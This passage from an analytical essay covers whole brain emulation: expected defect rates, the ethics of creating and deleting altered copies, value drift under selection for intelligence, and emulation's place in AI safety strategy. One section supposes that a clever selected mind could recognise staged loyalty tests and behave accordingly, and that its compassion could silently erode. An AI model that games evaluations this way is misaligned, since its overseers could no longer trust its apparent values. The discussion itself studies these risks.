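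The low average also obscures one disastrous trial. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody intended to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. According to *TGN1412*, a review of the case, all six began to react severely within minutes, as their immune cells released large amounts of signalling chemicals. Some of them were permanently injured. Anyone relying on the average for such trials would have expected none of the six to be seriously harmed.

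Animal tests had not revealed the danger. *Living in LALA land?*, a history of antibody engineering, reports that scientists later blamed differences between human and monkey immune cells, but suggests that they underestimated the role of another region of the antibody. The monkeys had shown a mild version of the reaction, which the developers should have taken more seriously. Developers who had emulated only mice and monkeys would face the same problem, since a fault in a mechanism that works differently in people might cause only slight symptoms in the animals. Drug developers now commonly treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next, and emulation developers could easily do the same.

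Drug development also provides an empirical comparison for p. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that only about 10 percent of drugs that enter human trials win approval, which makes p = 0.1 look like a reasonable guess for a new technology that has already passed its animal tests. But many of the rejected drugs were harmless and either didn't work or weren't worth selling, whereas an emulation method that didn't work could produce a damaged mind.

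### A worked estimate

Suppose each revision of the method has a 10 percent chance of working, and the developer runs one mind on each. On average, nine of the first ten human emulations would be defective. If the developer then uses the working method for 1,000 people in total, and 5 percent of scans fail, about 50 more emulations would be defective. That makes 59 out of 1,009, or 6 percent. The defect rate is therefore 90 percent or 6 percent, depending on how many emulations count as early.

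The second figure also assumes that the method the developer settled on was sound. If there is a 10 percent chance that it contained a slow fault, which spoiled 95 percent of the emulations and went unnoticed until all 1,000 existed, the expected number of defective emulations rises from 59 to 149, or about 15 percent of the total. The actual number would be close to either 59 or 959.

All of these inputs are guesses, and changing them would change the totals a lot. The prediction that most of the first few human emulations would be defective is more robust, because it holds as long as the first method probably contains a serious fault. The pigs, the neuroscientists' doubts and the failure of animal tests to predict the TGN1412 reaction all suggest that it would. There is much less evidence about later emulations. A low defect rate is possible once a method works, but a long run of healthy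 cloned animals from a mature technique would be better evidence for it than anything biologists have achieved so far.

### Defects from copying and defects from selection

Copying faults should become rarer over time, though perhaps slowly. The failures in the formula happen only once. After that, only the scan failure rate remains, and better equipment and quicker preservation could reduce it.

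Unlike the staged trials, direct selection has no point at which the failures end. In the earlier hypothetical case of 1,000 altered copies, about 270 lost more than 15 IQ points in a single round. That is 30 times the nine minds we would expect the staged trials to damage at one mind per revision, and the next round would start with another thousand copies.

But the operator can reduce the harm by making smaller changes. The table extends the same invented case, again assuming that halving the size of the changes halves the spread and cuts the average harm to a quarter. Every row assumes 1,000 variants and a perfect test.

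| Size of the changes | Best variant's gain | Worse than their parent | More than 15 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | +16 | 890 | 270 |
| Half | +10 | 730 | 1 |
| Quarter | +6 | 620 | 0 |

Halving the size of the changes keeps almost two thirds of the gain and removes nearly all of the severe impairment. An operator who ran the round twice with half-sized changes could gain about 20 points and produce perhaps two severely impaired variants, instead of gaining 16 points and producing 270. This is the strongest argument that direct selection need not produce large numbers of badly damaged minds.

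The benefit of smaller steps depends on harm growing smoothly with the size of a change. If a modest change to firing thresholds could suddenly cause seizures, smaller steps would protect the variants less than the table suggests. Smaller improvements also take more testing to detect. Smaller steps reduce the number of severely impaired minds but increase the number of rejected ones. Gaining 16 points takes one round with full-sized changes and about three with quarter-sized ones, so the operator would stop about 3,000 copies instead of 1,000.

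The kind of change may matter as much as its size. Among the cloned pigs, litters from cells in which researchers had replaced a particular gene averaged 0.6 healthy piglets, while litters from cells to which they had only added a gene averaged 1.5. The gap may come from how the researchers handled the cells and not from the genetic changes themselves, but an operator would still have to measure the alteration failure rate separately for each kind of change.

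The pigs are a poorer guide to repeated copying. Kurome and colleagues sometimes made clones from cells of earlier clones, and the average number of healthy piglets per litter fell from 1.7 after one round to 0.5 after two, but was 1.6 after three. Copying would not make an emulation deteriorate in this way, because its copies are exact. However, the operator's changes could accumulate over many rounds, including any harmful side effects that the tests had missed.

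Selection would also carry forward any faults left by the scan. If the first emulation had an unnoticed copying defect, all 1,000 variants would inherit it, and one might be selected only because its alteration happened to hide the symptoms. An operator who began selecting while scans were still unreliable would therefore add defects from selection to those from scanning, and would find it hard to tell them apart.

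## What is owed to defective emulations, and is it right to create them?

An operator who finds an emulation defective could keep running it, try to repair it, store the file or delete it. If the emulation has experiences, the operator is deciding what happens to a person who exists only because somebody accepted the risk of making a defective emulation.

### The principle of analogy

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes that while nobody knows whether software can suffer, people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as its original, and treat it as they ought to treat the original. He calls this the principle of analogy. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he imagines pinching a laboratory rat's tail, then putting on virtual reality gloves and pinching the tail of a simulated rat. Under the principle,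 the second act is as cruel as the first unless there is good evidence that the simulated rat feels nothing.

The principle would matter for animals before it mattered for people. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* reports that Sandberg expects researchers to start with pond snails and fruit flies and move on to mice. Laboratories face few restrictions on what they do to insects, so treating a fly emulation like a fly would give it little protection. Mice have more protection, and for them Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers, which would leave out the signals that correspond to pain.

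Sandberg told Ars Technica that the simplest evidence against an emulation having a mind would be internal electrical activity quite unlike the real animal's. He said something like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the emulation probably wasn't conscious, though he found that case more worrying.

This exception is a problem for defective emulations, because many of them would have unusual activity. A developer could cite a fault as evidence that there was nobody to harm, even though the same fault might be causing pain or confusion. Altered variants are also hard to judge, because no living person has a brain like theirs. A cautious developer would treat a variant like a person with the same symptoms, and would require much stronger evidence of unconsciousness than an odd-looking recording.

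### If emulations feel nothing

Both questions depend almost entirely on whether emulations are conscious. *Replication Ethics* (2017) concludes that if they aren't, they presumably have no ethical weight. An impaired variant would then be a faulty file, and the only victim would be the person whose brain the scan destroyed, who may have wrongly believed they would wake up as software. Sandberg told Live Science that a destructive scan is equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success.

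There are serious arguments that emulations would feel nothing. The philosopher John Searle argued that a simulated brain need not think, just as a computer simulation of a storm gets nobody wet. The usual reply is that thinking may be more like arithmetic than weather, and a simulated calculation really does produce the answer. Mandelbaum suggests that consciousness might depend on the way neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical form. If so, a model that left out this process could behave like a person without having any experiences, although a much more detailed model might still be conscious.

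Asking the emulation wouldn't settle whether it was conscious. Sandberg hopes that its answers would at least be philosophically relevant, but a faithful emulation of somebody who believes they are conscious would say it was conscious whether or not it was. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, one respondent made a similar point about survival, noting that an emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, still be enthusiastic.

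Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, cite two surveys on whether machines could be conscious. Half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 22 percent rejected it or leaned against it. Among consciousness researchers, 67 percent thought machines could be conscious and 12 percent thought not. However, a view's popularity is weak evidence in a field without an accepted theory. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give an emulation at least a 50 percent chance of being conscious and having moral interests. On current evidence, they consider it unreasonable to put the chance that its interests are comparable to a human's below 1 percent.

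Even a 1 percent chance that emulations are conscious has consequences. In the earlier hypothetical round of 1,000 variants, about 270 lost more than 15 IQ points, so the expected number of people harmed that badly would be 2.7, or 0.27 percent of the variants. This is close to the rate of serious adverse events among healthy volunteers in early drug trials, so the expected injuries alone would not look unusual. But the operator would also stop nearly all the variants, whereas the volunteers go home afterwards. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected number harmed would be 135, which no ethics committee would accept. The true number would be either 270 or none, because the doubt is about whether emulations in general are conscious.

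### Stop, store or repair

Sandberg thinks we would have a duty to take care of brain-damaged emulations. He argues that if it would be wrong to let a person in the same condition die, it would be wrong to shut down the emulation. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his worry that this could lead to a large number of emulation "patients" who use up resources, contribute nothing to the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure.

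Caring for the 270 worst-affected variants in a selection programme for 40 subjective years each would take 10,800 subjective years, more than five times as much computing as giving all 1,000 variants a two-year trial. That ratio would stay the same if computers became cheaper.

Storing an emulation costs far less than running it. At an assumed price of $20 a terabyte, the drives for one human emulation would cost roughly $26,000 to $52,000. A paused emulation feels nothing, so pausing ends any suffering at once and keeps a later repair possible, which doctors can't do for their patients. But a file that nobody ever intends to run again is little different from a deleted one. Bradley and Saad ask what would stop someone from eventually destroying the backups. Someone could also steal a stored emulation and run it, and an emulation that feared this might reasonably prefer deletion.

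The emulation's wishes should therefore count for a great deal. Many people with brain injuries value their lives, and an impaired emulation might also want to keep running. Others might have "existences not worth experiencing", as Sandberg put it in a talk that Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes. Some would be unable to say what they wanted. Storage seems the best default for these emulations, because an operator can restart them if storing them was a mistake.

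Altered variants should be easier to repair than emulations with scanning faults, because the operator has a record of every change. Reversing a change in a running variant would keep its memories of the trial, though its synapses might have adapted to the change. Restarting from the saved file is more reliable, but then a healthy copy runs while the impaired variant stays stopped. Whether this cures the variant or replaces it depends on what makes a copy the same person, and the defences of direct selection depend on that too.

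### Consent from the original

A selection programme would presumably begin with a volunteer who understood the odds and agreed to them. Every copy would remember agreeing, so the operator could argue that the copies had accepted the risk.

Consent to research, however, normally includes the right to withdraw. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether an emulation owes anything under a contract that only the original signed, and whether researchers could ethically terminate one that no longer wanted to work on the project. The volunteer also agrees to harm that falls mostly on others, because the variants live with the damage while the saved file stays healthy.

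A defender can reply that people often bind their future selves. Someone might write instructions for their own care in case they develop dementia, and doctors take them seriously even though the later patient can't confirm them. A new copy is at least as close to the person who signed the agreement as that patient is to their earlier self. If a copy wakes up, recalls the agreement and still wants to go ahead, the original's consent surely carries some moral weight.

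The original's consent justifies less as the alterations get larger. Bradley and Saad note that doctors need much stronger evidence of consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from someone having routine treatment, which benefits the patient. Most variants are in the donor's position. A variant may also be too confused to renew its consent, or an alteration may have made it more compliant, so its agreement means little. The original's consent could reasonably cover mild changes and short trials that a copy can end, but it can't justify keeping a copy in distress after it has asked to stop.

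Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment if a backup will replace it. He told Live Science that current rules on self-experimentation forbid this because they treat some acts as unacceptable for science even when the subject is willing. He added that views about acceptable risk have changed over time.

### The non-identity problem

Another defence is that an impaired variant has no complaint, because it would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers call the underlying puzzle the non-identity problem, and Derek Parfit wrote the best-known account of it. Suppose a woman conceives a child now, knowing that it will have a painful but bearable condition and that a child conceived two months later would be healthy. Most people think she acted wrongly, but it is hard to say whom she wronged, because waiting would have produced a different child,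 and the one she has is glad to be alive.

The defence covers only lives worth living, so it fails for the worst-off variants. Bradley and Saad also reject the general idea that enough good experiences cancel a wrong. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that winning a colleague a pay rise worth more than $1,000 doesn't justify later stealing $1,000 from her. The winning variant's happy life also can't compensate the 999 others.

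An operator could answer that theft makes the colleague worse off than she would have been, whereas a variant with a good life has lost nothing. That is true of an embryo, since a different embryo would have become a different child, but it is much less clear for an altered copy. The variant remembers a childhood and a career, and when it can't follow arguments it could follow yesterday, the change looks to it like an injury.

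The operator might object that the file was changed before it ran, so no healthy version of this copy ever had an experience. But it would be strange if the same damage were harmful only when the operator caused it after starting the emulation. Parfit's own response is that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody in particular. On this view, an operator who runs an impaired copy when they could have run a healthy one needs to justify that choice.

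### Deletion as forgetting

Shulman explains why some emulations might not mind being deleted. According to Parfit, what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character, which a copy could provide. On such a view, replacing an emulation with a copy saved the night before might be no worse than waking up with no memory of the previous evening. Shulman adds that people with a narrower idea of survival might still accept deletion for a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects.

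Shulman supports this with a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But Shulman acknowledges that the question concerned a person's later self, not a sibling copy. A rejected variant has no later self, and the selected variant shares its past only up to the moment of copying.

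The comparison with a forgotten evening also depends on the length of the trial. Deleting a variant after an hour erases an hour of experience, but deleting it after two years erases everything it learned and any friendships it made. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mentions the view that deleting branches may be permissible as long as memories persist, but a selection programme would not preserve the rejected variants' memories. Bradley and Saad add that death could be worse for an emulation than for a human if the emulation could otherwise have lived indefinitely.

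Forgetting doesn't undo pain either. A patient who wakes during surgery and later remembers nothing has still suffered. At most, Shulman's argument justifies the deletion, and the suffering before it needs a separate justification.

Operators could choose to emulate people who accept deletion, and Shulman expects operators to strengthen that attitude through training. This would remove some of the emulations' fear, but a preference the operator installed is a poor justification for deletion. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to want to fly into the Sun. Bradley and Saad doubt that making such a being is clearly acceptable, and point out that its values might change if it could reflect on them.

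The appeals to non-identity and to forgetting also undermine each other. The first treats a variant as a new person who would not otherwise have existed, in which case deleting it kills somebody. The second treats it as the same person as its healthy siblings, so that deletion erases only some memories, but then altering it injured somebody who already existed. An operator can consistently hold the second view and rely on the original's consent, as if one volunteer were taking 1,000 drugs. This is the most coherent case for direct selection, but it supports only short trials of mild changes.

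### Discarding an embryo and deleting a mind

Choosing one embryo out of ten usually means keeping the other nine frozen or discarding them. Whether this resembles stopping nine variants of an emulated mind depends on why ending a life is wrong.

| Moral view | Not implanting an embryo | Deleting a running variant |
|---|---|---|
| Only beings that can have experiences have interests | Wrongs nobody | Wrongs somebody, if the variant is conscious |
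| Human beings have full moral status from conception | Ends or abandons a human life | Depends on whether software can be a person |
| Killing is wrong because it takes away a valuable future | A grave loss, if the embryo and the later adult are one individual | A grave loss |
| Psychological continuity is what matters | No loss, since there is no psychology yet | A smaller loss if a close copy survives |
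| Only the total amount of welfare matters | Matters through who lives instead | The same, plus any suffering during the trial |

An embryo at this stage is a ball of perhaps 100 cells with no neurons, so people who base moral status on experience see a very large difference between discarding it and stopping an emulated variant. Those who give full status from conception may see no difference, or may even think the embryo has the stronger claim. For people who care about total welfare, the difference lies mainly in what the variant goes through before it is stopped. Apart from the view based on conception, these views either favour embryo selection or are neutral about stopping the variant, and none holds that an embryo suffers.

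An altered file that nobody has run falls between the two cases. Like the embryo, it has had no experiences of its own, but it already contains somebody's memories and plans. Rejecting bad changes by analysing the file without running it would avoid most of these objections, but nobody knows how to do that.

### Protecting minds that others control

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, considers the power that creators would have over emulations, or "sims", rather than the suffering of emulations. Someone is extremely vulnerable if they need something to flourish, can get it from only one other person, and that person is free to withhold it. An emulation would depend in this way on whoever controlled its hardware, even if it had an adult's abilities.

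Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, but with an implant that lets another man change the child's moods and intelligence or kill the child instantly. Accepting would be fine if everyone always acted justly, but plainly wrong in a world of sadists. Real people fall somewhere in between, so Chomanski concludes that whether it is right to create emulations depends largely on the institutions that restrain the people who control them.

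The obvious ways to protect emulations are licences for creators, inspections and research ethics boards. Chomanski is sceptical of all three because the officials would be as self-interested as the creators, and cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. Chomanski prefers competition, in which emulations that earned money could hire protection agencies or choose their citizenship, and could leave a bad protector for a better one.

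This would work least well for the emulations that most need it, because a defective variant might be unable to earn, and one on trial might have no contact with the outside world. Chomanski admits that the market solution fails for animal emulations, and suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. That arrangement would also suit impaired human emulations better than agencies would. It could tempt people to let abuse continue until it was worth suing over, so Chomanski proposes liability insurers, who would have a reason to prevent the abuse.

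### Ten ways to wrong an emulation

Bradley and Saad consider what a company might do to an emulation to make it safe and useful. Their imaginary emulation, Emma, begins as a blend of thousands of people's scans, so she isn't a copy of any one person. Engineers adjust her by trial and error through millions of subjective years of confusion, erase her memories, stage false escapes to test her loyalty, and then sell copies of her. Bradley and Saad identify ten possible wrongs: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement.

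Selection for intelligence alone wouldn't need all ten, since the operator could tell the variants the truth and leave their beliefs alone. But the procedure does involve creating minds in order to test them, watching them closely, confining them and stopping most of them. Fixing one problem can worsen another. Backups reduce destruction but may mean creating more minds, and disabling pain might impair the emulation. Bradley and Saad add that an emulation might suffer in ways no human can imagine, which is a particular worry for altered variants.

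An operator might say that a less scrupulous rival would do worse. Bradley and Saad reply that companies that all reason this way create the race they are using as an excuse. They don't claim that ethical treatment is impossible. Emma's case is deliberately extreme, but it is a fair warning, because the features that make emulations attractive for selection also make them easy to mistreat.

### Safeguards and their cost

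The proposed safeguards range from cheap adjustments to a ban.

| Safeguard | Source | Cost to a selection programme |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual painkillers | Sandberg | Little computing, but test scores might not hold once pain returned |
| Storing rejected copies | Sandberg | Tens of thousands of dollars per mind, plus security |
| Lifelong care for impaired copies | Sandberg | Several times the computing used for the trials |
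| Emulations own their hardware, with encryption | Sandberg | The operator could not alter or stop a copy without its agreement |
| Rights against shutdown and experiments | Gizmodo | Ends direct selection except among willing copies |
| Licences, inspections and review boards | Chomanski | Delay and fees, with doubtful protection |
| Lawsuits on behalf of copies | Chomanski | Damages or insurance that rise with the number of impaired minds |
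| Taxes on mistreatment | Bradley and Saad | A higher price for each risky variant |
| Ban on risky systems, or a moratorium | Bradley and Saad | Ends the programme while it lasts |

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would go furthest. Gizmodo quotes him comparing the first conscious machines to infants deliberately engineered with mental deficits for research, who would feel their deficits and have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. The analogy closely fits direct selection, because the operator knows in advance that most changes will do harm.

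Short of a ban, insurance and taxes would probably change operators' behaviour most, because they make harm expensive before it happens. In the earlier example, making smaller changes removed nearly all of the severe impairment, and an operator who had to pay for each impaired mind would have a strong reason to make smaller changes. Embryo selection would avoid nearly all of these costs until someone scanned the resulting adult.

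## Would minds selected for intelligence keep human values?

A selected emulation could also harm other people, and a more able one could do more harm. The person who proposed direct selection liked it partly because it starts from a human mind. But they also thought that selecting for intelligence in a brain nobody understands would probably cause value drift, a change in what the mind cares about.

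### Why values would change

An operator who adjusts one type of neuron can't confine the effect to reasoning, because the same type of neuron is probably also involved in affection, fear and anger. If the operator tests only reasoning, a variant that solves more puzzles but cares less about its children will pass.

Some of the drift would be random. Suppose each round of selection typically moves a variant's compassion by one unit, up or down. Random steps partly cancel out, so ten rounds would typically move it by only about three units (the square root of 10). But selection adds a steady push if ability and compassion are linked, just as breeding cows for milk steadily lowered their fertility. The expected push in each round is

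shift = i × c × σᵥ

Here i is the selection intensity, σᵥ is the spread in how much different changes affect compassion, and c is the correlation between a change's effect on the test score and its effect on compassion. With 1,000 variants, i is 3.24. If c were −0.2, a fairly weak correlation chosen for illustration, each round would lower compassion by about 0.65σᵥ on average. Random changes in compassion would be larger than this steady decline after one round, but the decline would overtake them by the third round and be twice as large by the tenth. Nobody knows how large c is or whether it is negative. A change that improved self-control, for example, might make a mind both smarter and kinder.

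Drugs that change personality are the nearest thing to evidence. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that making somebody much more intelligent would be a far larger intervention, which is a fair concern about long selection programmes. But most people who take antidepressants still love the same people and hold much the same principles, so a modest change to a mind need not alter its values much.

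### Slow rounds, early stops and character tests

The proposer suggested leaving long gaps between rounds of selection, so that each improved mind had time to work out how to run the next round with less value drift. A mind might eventually be able to improve itself without changing its values any further, possibly before they had drifted far. Another option was to stop after a modest gain in intelligence and let the slightly superhuman minds work on designing a safe AI from scratch.

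If the rounds were slow, the altered minds would be judging their own drift. A mind that had lost a little compassion might see nothing wrong with losing a little more. An operator could restart an unaltered copy of the original at each round and give it a veto. The copy might not be able to follow the reasoning of a much more capable variant, but it could still judge how the variant behaved.

Shulman suggests ways to examine an emulation's loyalties, including long psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of its software. An operator could also stage the same situation hundreds of times from one saved state. If the operator discarded the 900 variants out of 1,000 whose values seemed to have shifted most, then chose the most intelligent of the other 100, the gain in the earlier invented example would fall from 16 IQ points to 10. That loss is modest only if the tests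 measure values well, and a clever variant might realise that a situation was staged and behave accordingly.

Hanson expects checks like these to take a lot of work. In a reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, he argued that values in a large mind may be hard to separate from everything else, which could make differences between copies hard to find and remove. He thought Shulman seemed to imagine values as a small file that every copy could easily share. He added that evolution has long shaped people to be loyal members of teams, so pushing them further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

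Shulman also suggests replacing each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state. This would stop copies from changing their values through experience. It wouldn't help if altering the mind had already changed its values, because the saved state would include those changes.

Slow rounds and early stops only work if everyone who can alter emulations accepts them, so the proposer thought it safer to regulate emulation heavily, or leave it to a monopoly, than to make it widely available. People who worry more about who would control the monopoly than about accidents would disagree. A monopolist short of computing power might also be tempted to run one emulation very fast and alone, which could damage its mind. Giving it company on the same hardware would slow it down but need no extra computing power.

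### Could a slightly altered human be worse than extinction?

The proposer expected that the designers of an AI built from scratch would either get its goals right, making the future about as good as possible, or get them wrong, killing everyone. An upload starts with human values, so partly corrupting them seemed likely to lead to something in between. The proposer conceded that uploads also made outcomes worse than extinction slightly more likely, because human brains already have a capacity for malice.

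One critic thought outcomes worse than extinction were much more likely. A mind indifferent to people might kill them all, but one that had lost its compassion, kept its cruelty or love of power, and still wanted people around might keep them alive to suffer.

The proposer replied that losing a goal altogether matters more as a mind becomes more powerful. A change in how much weight the mind gives each goal may matter less, because a powerful mind might come close to satisfying all its goals at once.

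A simple model supports this. Suppose a mind divides its resources so as to maximise the sum, over all its goals, of

weight × log(resources spent on that goal)

The best division gives each goal a share of the resources equal to its share of the total weight. If the welfare of others has 20 percent of the weight, it gets 20 percent of the resources. If selection halves that weight and leaves the other weights unchanged, the share falls to 11 percent (10 out of 90). If the mind's greater ability also makes it a thousand times richer, other people still get more than 500 times as much as before, but they get nothing if the weight falls to zero.

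The critic answered that nobody can fully satisfy both empathy and sadism. The proposer replied that most pairs of goals aren't directly opposed, which is true, but empathy and sadism are. When goals are opposed, behavior depends on which is stronger. Suppose compassion has a weight of 20, enjoyment of other people's pain has a weight of 2, and each round of selection cuts compassion by a fifth. Compassion is still slightly stronger after ten rounds, at 2.1, but weaker after the eleventh, at 1.7. Tests in the earlier rounds would have shown a mind gradually becoming colder, and then its treatment of others would suddenly reverse.

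The objection is therefore strong against a long selection programme but much weaker against one or two rounds that start from a kind person. Even perfectly preserved human values wouldn't guarantee good behaviour, however. Very unequal societies have rarely treated their weakest members well, and a group of far more able emulations would create such a society.

### Who would volunteer first

Early scans will probably destroy the brain, and the emulation may be defective, so the first volunteers are likely to be unusually willing to take risks. A selection programme would also need somebody who didn't mind creating many broken copies of themselves.

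Suppose that 80 percent of people are cautious and 20 percent are reckless, and that one cautious person in 10,000 would volunteer for a scan, compared with one reckless person in 500. Then 83 percent of the volunteers would be reckless. If a tenth of the cautious volunteers and half of the reckless ones would also agree to trials that break their copies, 96 percent of those who agreed would be reckless. These invented figures show how quickly two moderate filters can remove the people an operator would most want. The most coherent ethical case for direct selection depends on the original's consent, but asking for consent makes this problem worse, because the people who agree most readily may be the least troubled by the harm.

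Someone suggested to the proposer that the first emulations could come from people who had already died and had their brains preserved, so they would not have to choose between life and a risky scan. But these people might not care any more than others about defective copies. The proposer also hoped that people keen on uploading would tend to worry about the dangers of AI. One reader pointed out that this might be true only in the other direction, since people who worry about AI often like the idea of uploading, but the typical uploading enthusiast may never have thought about the risk.

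A regulator or monopolist could do better by choosing among volunteers instead of taking whoever came first. They could also let people other than the emulation and its original decide on alterations.

### Competition and risky changes

Even careful operators might not be able to stay careful in an economy like Hanson's, where most emulations barely earn the cost of their hardware. Suppose hardware costs $100 a day and a day's work earns $100. An emulation that does 5 percent less work than its rivals earns $95 and can't pay for its hardware.

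Shulman warns that in such a market, operators may have to adopt any change that raises productivity, even if it also raises the risk of insanity or altered values. Over time, this could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless, even if no individual operator wanted that outcome. LessWrong's encyclopedia-style page *Whole Brain Emulation* describes a related danger, that the values of the most copied uploads could come to dominate society.

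A country could ban the risky changes, but Shulman expects this to be expensive. If economies run by emulations doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed the changes could soon overtake one that didn't, and other governments might drop their rules to keep up. Shulman thinks only some form of global control could reliably stop this.

Groups of copies that share the same values might make global control easier. Two rival governments could each contribute copies to joint inspection teams, then reset the teams to saved states so that no inspector brought back secrets. Such groups could also enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship, so their values would matter a great deal. Shulman therefore recommends shaping the first emulations "through careful selection, testing, and cultivation". Hanson thinks that shared values improve coordination only a little, and that property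 rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits more cheaply.

An operator could make this kind of careful selection without altering a brain, by choosing to upload a person whose conduct over several decades was well documented. Such a record is better evidence of character than any test of a new variant. The operator would have to accept someone who wasn't the cleverest candidate.

### Is genetic selection safer?

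Genetic selection should disturb values less than altering a developed brain, because a selected child's brain grows from gene variants that people already carry, and the child learns what to care about from other people, as other children do.

The formula for drift gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. For the best of 10 embryos, the selection intensity i is 1.54. If the genetic score had a correlation of −0.1 with compassion among siblings, an invented figure, the chosen child would be on average about 0.15 standard deviations less compassionate than a typical sibling. That is too small for a family to notice, but ten generations of such selection could add up to a noticeable drop of about 1.5 standard deviations.

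The evidence from living people is encouraging but indirect. The 2026 study linked higher genetic scores to slightly better mental health. But good mental health isn't the same as good character, and studying ordinary children can't show how they would use great power.

A related worry is that selection for IQ might make people more capable but no more reflective. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that intelligence and rationality are different abilities, so a person can have much more of one than the other. The proposer of direct selection accepted that embryo selection might not improve rationality, but thought that it was very unlikely to make people less rational.

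A selected adult would still have to agree to a scan, so the same bias towards risk-takers would apply. Once emulated, they would face the same commercial pressure to accept risky changes.

### AI is arriving first

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when the first emulations arrived. In 2026, AI is far ahead of emulation. AI does many kinds of skilled work, while Eon's simulated fly cannot form memories, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out.

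According to the memo on emulation and the AI transition, expert forecasts for human emulation begin in the mid-2040s, and most are for only a few seconds of brain activity. The memo predicts that AI will match human abilities within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. An AI at that level could speed up emulation, but technicians would still have to grow neurons for experiments, test the method on at least one mouse, and slice and scan a human brain. The memo estimates that these steps would take about six months if everything worked the first time, but would probably take more than a year.

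Direct selection would be slower and far more expensive. At the memo's prices, one round of two-year trials for 1,000 variants would cost $70 billion to $280 billion, or $8 billion to $31 billion with early screening. One percent of the AI chips the memo expects to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations, which would need eight years to complete the full trials at five times human speed. The hardware for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

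An operator who wanted to reach superintelligence by selecting emulations would therefore need almost everyone else to stop improving AI. The memo concludes that emulation could matter to the AI transition only during a global moratorium. If a moratorium is equally likely to collapse in any month, the chance that it lasts for T months is

e^(−T/L)

where L is its average length. With an average length of one year, the chance of lasting 12 months, long enough for a first emulation on the memo's assumptions, is 37 percent. If selection took another two years, the chance of lasting long enough would be 5 percent. Genetic selection would need a moratorium that lasted for at least 20 years.

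The memo then estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring the first emulation forward by about 0.3 months. The author sees a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all and a 10 percent chance that the world would agree to a moratorium. Allowing for the small chance that 0.3 months would make the difference, these figures imply that the money would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about three in a million. The inputs are guesses, but the result would stay small even if several of them were too low by a factor of three.

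The memo also argues that an emulation would probably not be a better starting point than an AI. Researchers can inspect AI models more easily, will have tested them far more, and can train them on a huge amount of human writing about right and wrong. That training answers only part of the case for emulation, because a system can know what people value without valuing it. An emulation starts with a person's values, but it loses some of that advantage with every alteration that changes what it cares about.

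### Would emulation research make AI more dangerous?

The critic who warned that a trained emulation might slowly drift away from its original also argues that emulation research does harm long before it succeeds. Before researchers can emulate a complete person, they will learn to reproduce parts of the brain, such as a patch of cortex or the rules by which neurons learn. These partial emulations couldn't preserve anybody's character, but AI developers might be able to enlarge them and train them into something powerful with no human values. Since complete emulation is so hard, a research programme is much more likely to stall partway than to finish. A large project might try to keep its partial results secret, but the critic doubts it could do so for the many years required.

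The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours raises similar concerns in *Whole brain emulation*. It also notes that gradual progress, with researchers emulating simple animals before people, would give society some warning.

One reply to the critic is that AI companies are making rapid progress without help from neuroscience. The critic answers that this undermines the case for emulation. If an emulated human could do something important that AI can't, researchers would have to put that ability into a computer before they finished the emulation, and AI developers could copy it. Otherwise, there would be little reason to build one for AI safety. This is a strong argument against trying to overtake AI with emulations, but not against building them for their values or for medicine.

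The size of the danger is less clear. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress. The critic agrees that neuroscience has contributed little, but thinks this is because brain emulation hasn't got very far. Both could be right, since the memo estimates the average effect of extra spending, while the critic is concerned with a project that comes close to success.

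Some kinds of research may be safer than others. The proposer of direct selection suggested in 2016 that people could improve brain scanning without improving models of neurons, since AI developers would probably find scans less useful than neuron models. Someone replied that data from many brains might teach AI systems to think, and that this would happen long before the first upload.

One defender of brain mapping argues that wiring diagrams could help to explain innate human drives such as compassion. These seem to depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons, and researchers characterise only about ten groups a year. At that rate the work would take centuries, but a wiring diagram might show which groups to study first. Anyone selecting emulations could also use this knowledge to try to avoid altering the circuits that produce compassion.

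### Why some people still work on emulation

Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, started working on the subject mainly to reduce the risks from AI. In the essay for Asimov Press, Schons is now "less certain" that this will work because AI is developing so quickly. The essay gives other reasons to continue, such as applying the brain's ways of computing elsewhere and studying how consciousness relates to neural activity.

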